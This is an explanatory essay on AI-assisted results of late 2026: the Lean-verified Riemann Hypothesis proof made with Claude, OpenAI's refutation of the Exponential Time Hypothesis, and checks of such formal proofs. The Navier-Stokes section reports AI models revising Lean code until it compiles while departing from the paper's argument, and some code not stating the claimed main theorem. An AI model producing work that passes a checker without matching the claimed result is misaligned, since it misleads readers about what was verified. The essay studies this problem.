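The zeta function of a complex number s is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would imply very precise estimates of the number of primes below a given number.

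On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper setting out the argument. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The communities had used four questions from Buzzard's post, published eight days before the release.

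| Question | What could go wrong | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | A statement with a famous name may mean something else. | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined. |
| Does the code compile? | Files may be missing, or the code may work only on the author's computer. | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
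| Does the code prove that statement? | It may prove a similar-looking theorem with altered definitions. | Two separate programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | It may exploit a bug in Lean. | Several kernels checked the exported proof, away from the original code. |

Mathlib's statement is one line long. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement was in the library before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have weakened it to make the task easier.

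*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs these checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the release. By that evening, two separately written kernels had accepted the entire proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company that produced the proof. This would be a weakness if nobody else had checked, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs.

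The Lean and Mathlib communities list Lean's official kernel among those that checked the exported proof. But according to the Russian-language news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's own run of that check was still running on 22 November. Someone else may have finished first. The official kernel had already accepted each file separately, so this uncertainty matters little.

The proof uses all three standard axioms, including choice, but this matters less than it would for Cantor's theorem. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers: for every n above 1, the divisors of n add up to less than

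H + e^H × log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For example, the divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the bound for n = 12 is about 28.32. A calculation can test the bound for any given n, just as it can test Goldbach's conjecture for any given even number, so a finitist who regards infinite sets as a consistent fiction still has to accept the claim.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Lean check meets none of these conditions by itself, though it makes acceptance much more likely.

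### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's announcement of 26 October was harder to believe, because it contradicted an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for 25 years. The assumption is about 3-SAT. In this problem, we are given a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and must decide whether we can choose truth values for all n variables that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This assumption is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and researchers have used it to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast solution.

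OpenAI's model found an algorithm for which, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent is at most a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so for any c the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant, it equals 1 when n is 65,536, so the algorithm is no better than trying every combination. It falls to ½ only when n is 2^256, or about 10^77. The result changes what computer scientists can assume in their proofs, but it doesn't make any program faster.

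OpenAI dates its model's proof to 16 October and the Lean check to the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean theorem gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that this bound is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A reader also has to check how the formal statement defines an algorithm and counts its steps.

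Some experts accepted the result almost at once. The mathematical consultant John D. Cook titled his 27 October post *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). Fortnow wrote a day later that the hypothesis was "toast", although he had not verified the proof. By then Anthropic had released its own paper on the result, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version of the proof.

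Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised, but said that the research built around it would not disappear. Impagliazzo was uneasy, and would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain their thinking.

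All three warned against treating their involvement as a certificate. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference. As of 7 November, the experts had not given their verdict, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

### Two proofs of one theorem

OpenAI's earlier result, released on 8 September, is that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down after a finite time. One model found a proof after 88 hours and a second took another 17 hours to formalise it, according to the essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). OpenAI published a paper and Lean code. It described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper, so readers could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the paper's argument.

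Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple case in which a Lean check misses an error in the original proof. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid proof that uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but it had not checked the original one.

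The same thing happened less obviously with Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper breaks a function into waves and divides each wave by a number of the form (√2 − 1)a + b, where a and b are integers, not both zero. None of these divisors is zero, because √2 is irrational, but some are very small. For a = 70 and b = −29, the divisor is about −0.005, so dividing by it makes the wave about 198 times larger. The lemma has to show that the waves still add up to a smooth function.

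The paper's lemma requires four more derivatives of the original function than it controls in the result, while the Lean version requires five more. In both versions, dividing by the small numbers accounts for one of these. The paper uses the other three to make the waves shrink like the cube of their frequency, which is just enough to keep the sum finite. The Lean code uses four, which makes the waves shrink like the fourth power. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker than the paper's, and would have passed the check even if the paper's version had been wrong.

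A second mismatch is in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The paper cites a published theorem here, while the Lean code uses a different argument instead. The resulting bound contains an additional quantity and does not imply the paper's bound.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to how AI systems translate proofs. The model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards the model for following the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from the paper. They also argue that no computer program could resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that translating any particular paper is hard.

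They found two mismatches but do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI acknowledges its models may have found two distinct proofs. Both could be right, and if they are, a reader of the paper would know that the theorem is true but not whether the paper's proof is sound. Similarly, Alfred Kempe's readers had a true theorem about maps and a proof with a hidden mistake.

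Sometimes the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the main theorem, he writes in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so the danger was that readers would see Lean code and not check what it proved.

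### Was the expected result easier to accept?

Mathematicians had believed the Riemann Hypothesis for decades, and most computer scientists had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Lean groups certified the proof of the first within a day, but the reviewers of the disproof of the second had not reported after twelve days. Belief bias would produce this pattern.

But the two reviews had different purposes. The Lean groups checked whether a particular file proves a particular statement, which computers can do in hours. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams set out to study the written argument and what it means for their field. By late November, nobody had finished a comparable review of the Riemann proof, because no complete written version existed. If Fortnow and Cook are typical, experts who did not wait for the review accepted the unexpected result about as quickly as the expected one.

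Other differences could explain the rest. Buzzard published his four questions more than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement about 3-SAT, but the Lean groups had them ready when the Riemann proof appeared. The fame of the Riemann Hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers. Alpöge had also left mathematicians no alternative to the Lean code, while anyone who doubted the 3-SAT algorithm could read a paper about it.

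Liking the conclusion doesn't fully explain why people welcomed the Riemann proof, because they had good reason to doubt that Claude had found one, even if they were sure that the hypothesis was true. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI, and expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year.

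Some extra caution about an unexpected result is reasonable. In an invented example, an expert is 99% sure that the Riemann Hypothesis is true and thinks there is a 10% chance that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and a proof of a false claim is a thousand times less likely to pass all the checks than a proof of a true one. If proofs of both results pass, the expert should be about 99.999% sure that the Riemann Hypothesis is true and 99.1% sure that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Both results are then very likely, but further review could remove much more doubt about the second.

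Because the Riemann result was expected, Lean's acceptance of it would not have made anyone suspicious, even if its formal statement had been subtly wrong. Many sceptics would have looked for an error in the 3-SAT statement. The Lean groups therefore checked the Riemann statement separately, which is worth doing most carefully when everyone already believes the theorem.

These are only two cases, and they differ in too many ways to measure the effect of belief. But they show that specialists can give up a widely used assumption within days. Like Gödel's theorem, the result about 3-SAT gave them no obvious premise to reject. Williams's doubts also show that specialists never all shared the assumption.

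### Correct but not yet understood

A person can be certain that a machine-checked theorem is true without knowing why. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admitted presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to Business Standard, he also wrote that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that his talk of a 250,000-page proof had been a joke.

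His announcement, reproduced at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of the method. Sergei Stepanov proved an easier version of the Riemann Hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers, by counting the solutions of an equation indirectly. He constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is repeated m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

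Mathematicians can show that a polynomial has a repeated root by differentiating it, but they cannot differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says that the new proof imitates repeated roots with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to study primes up to X. A specialist can learn the strategy from this description, but not how the proof carries it out. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains some of the methods.

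Lean can help people understand a proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to check a theorem he still had "small lingering doubts" about. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified the theorem with only minor corrections and simplified the proof, without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way through the jungle of the argument. In this case, the people who wrote the formal proof were mathematicians and could discuss it with Scholze as they worked.

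Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was much less useful in this respect. Dozens of copies of the model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days, proving 30,300 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles's proof had already persuaded mathematicians in the 1990s, so further confirmation added little. The Riemann proof is different because the theorem was new, but mathematicians will learn more from a version they can read. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly and thinks much of the code may be unnecessary.
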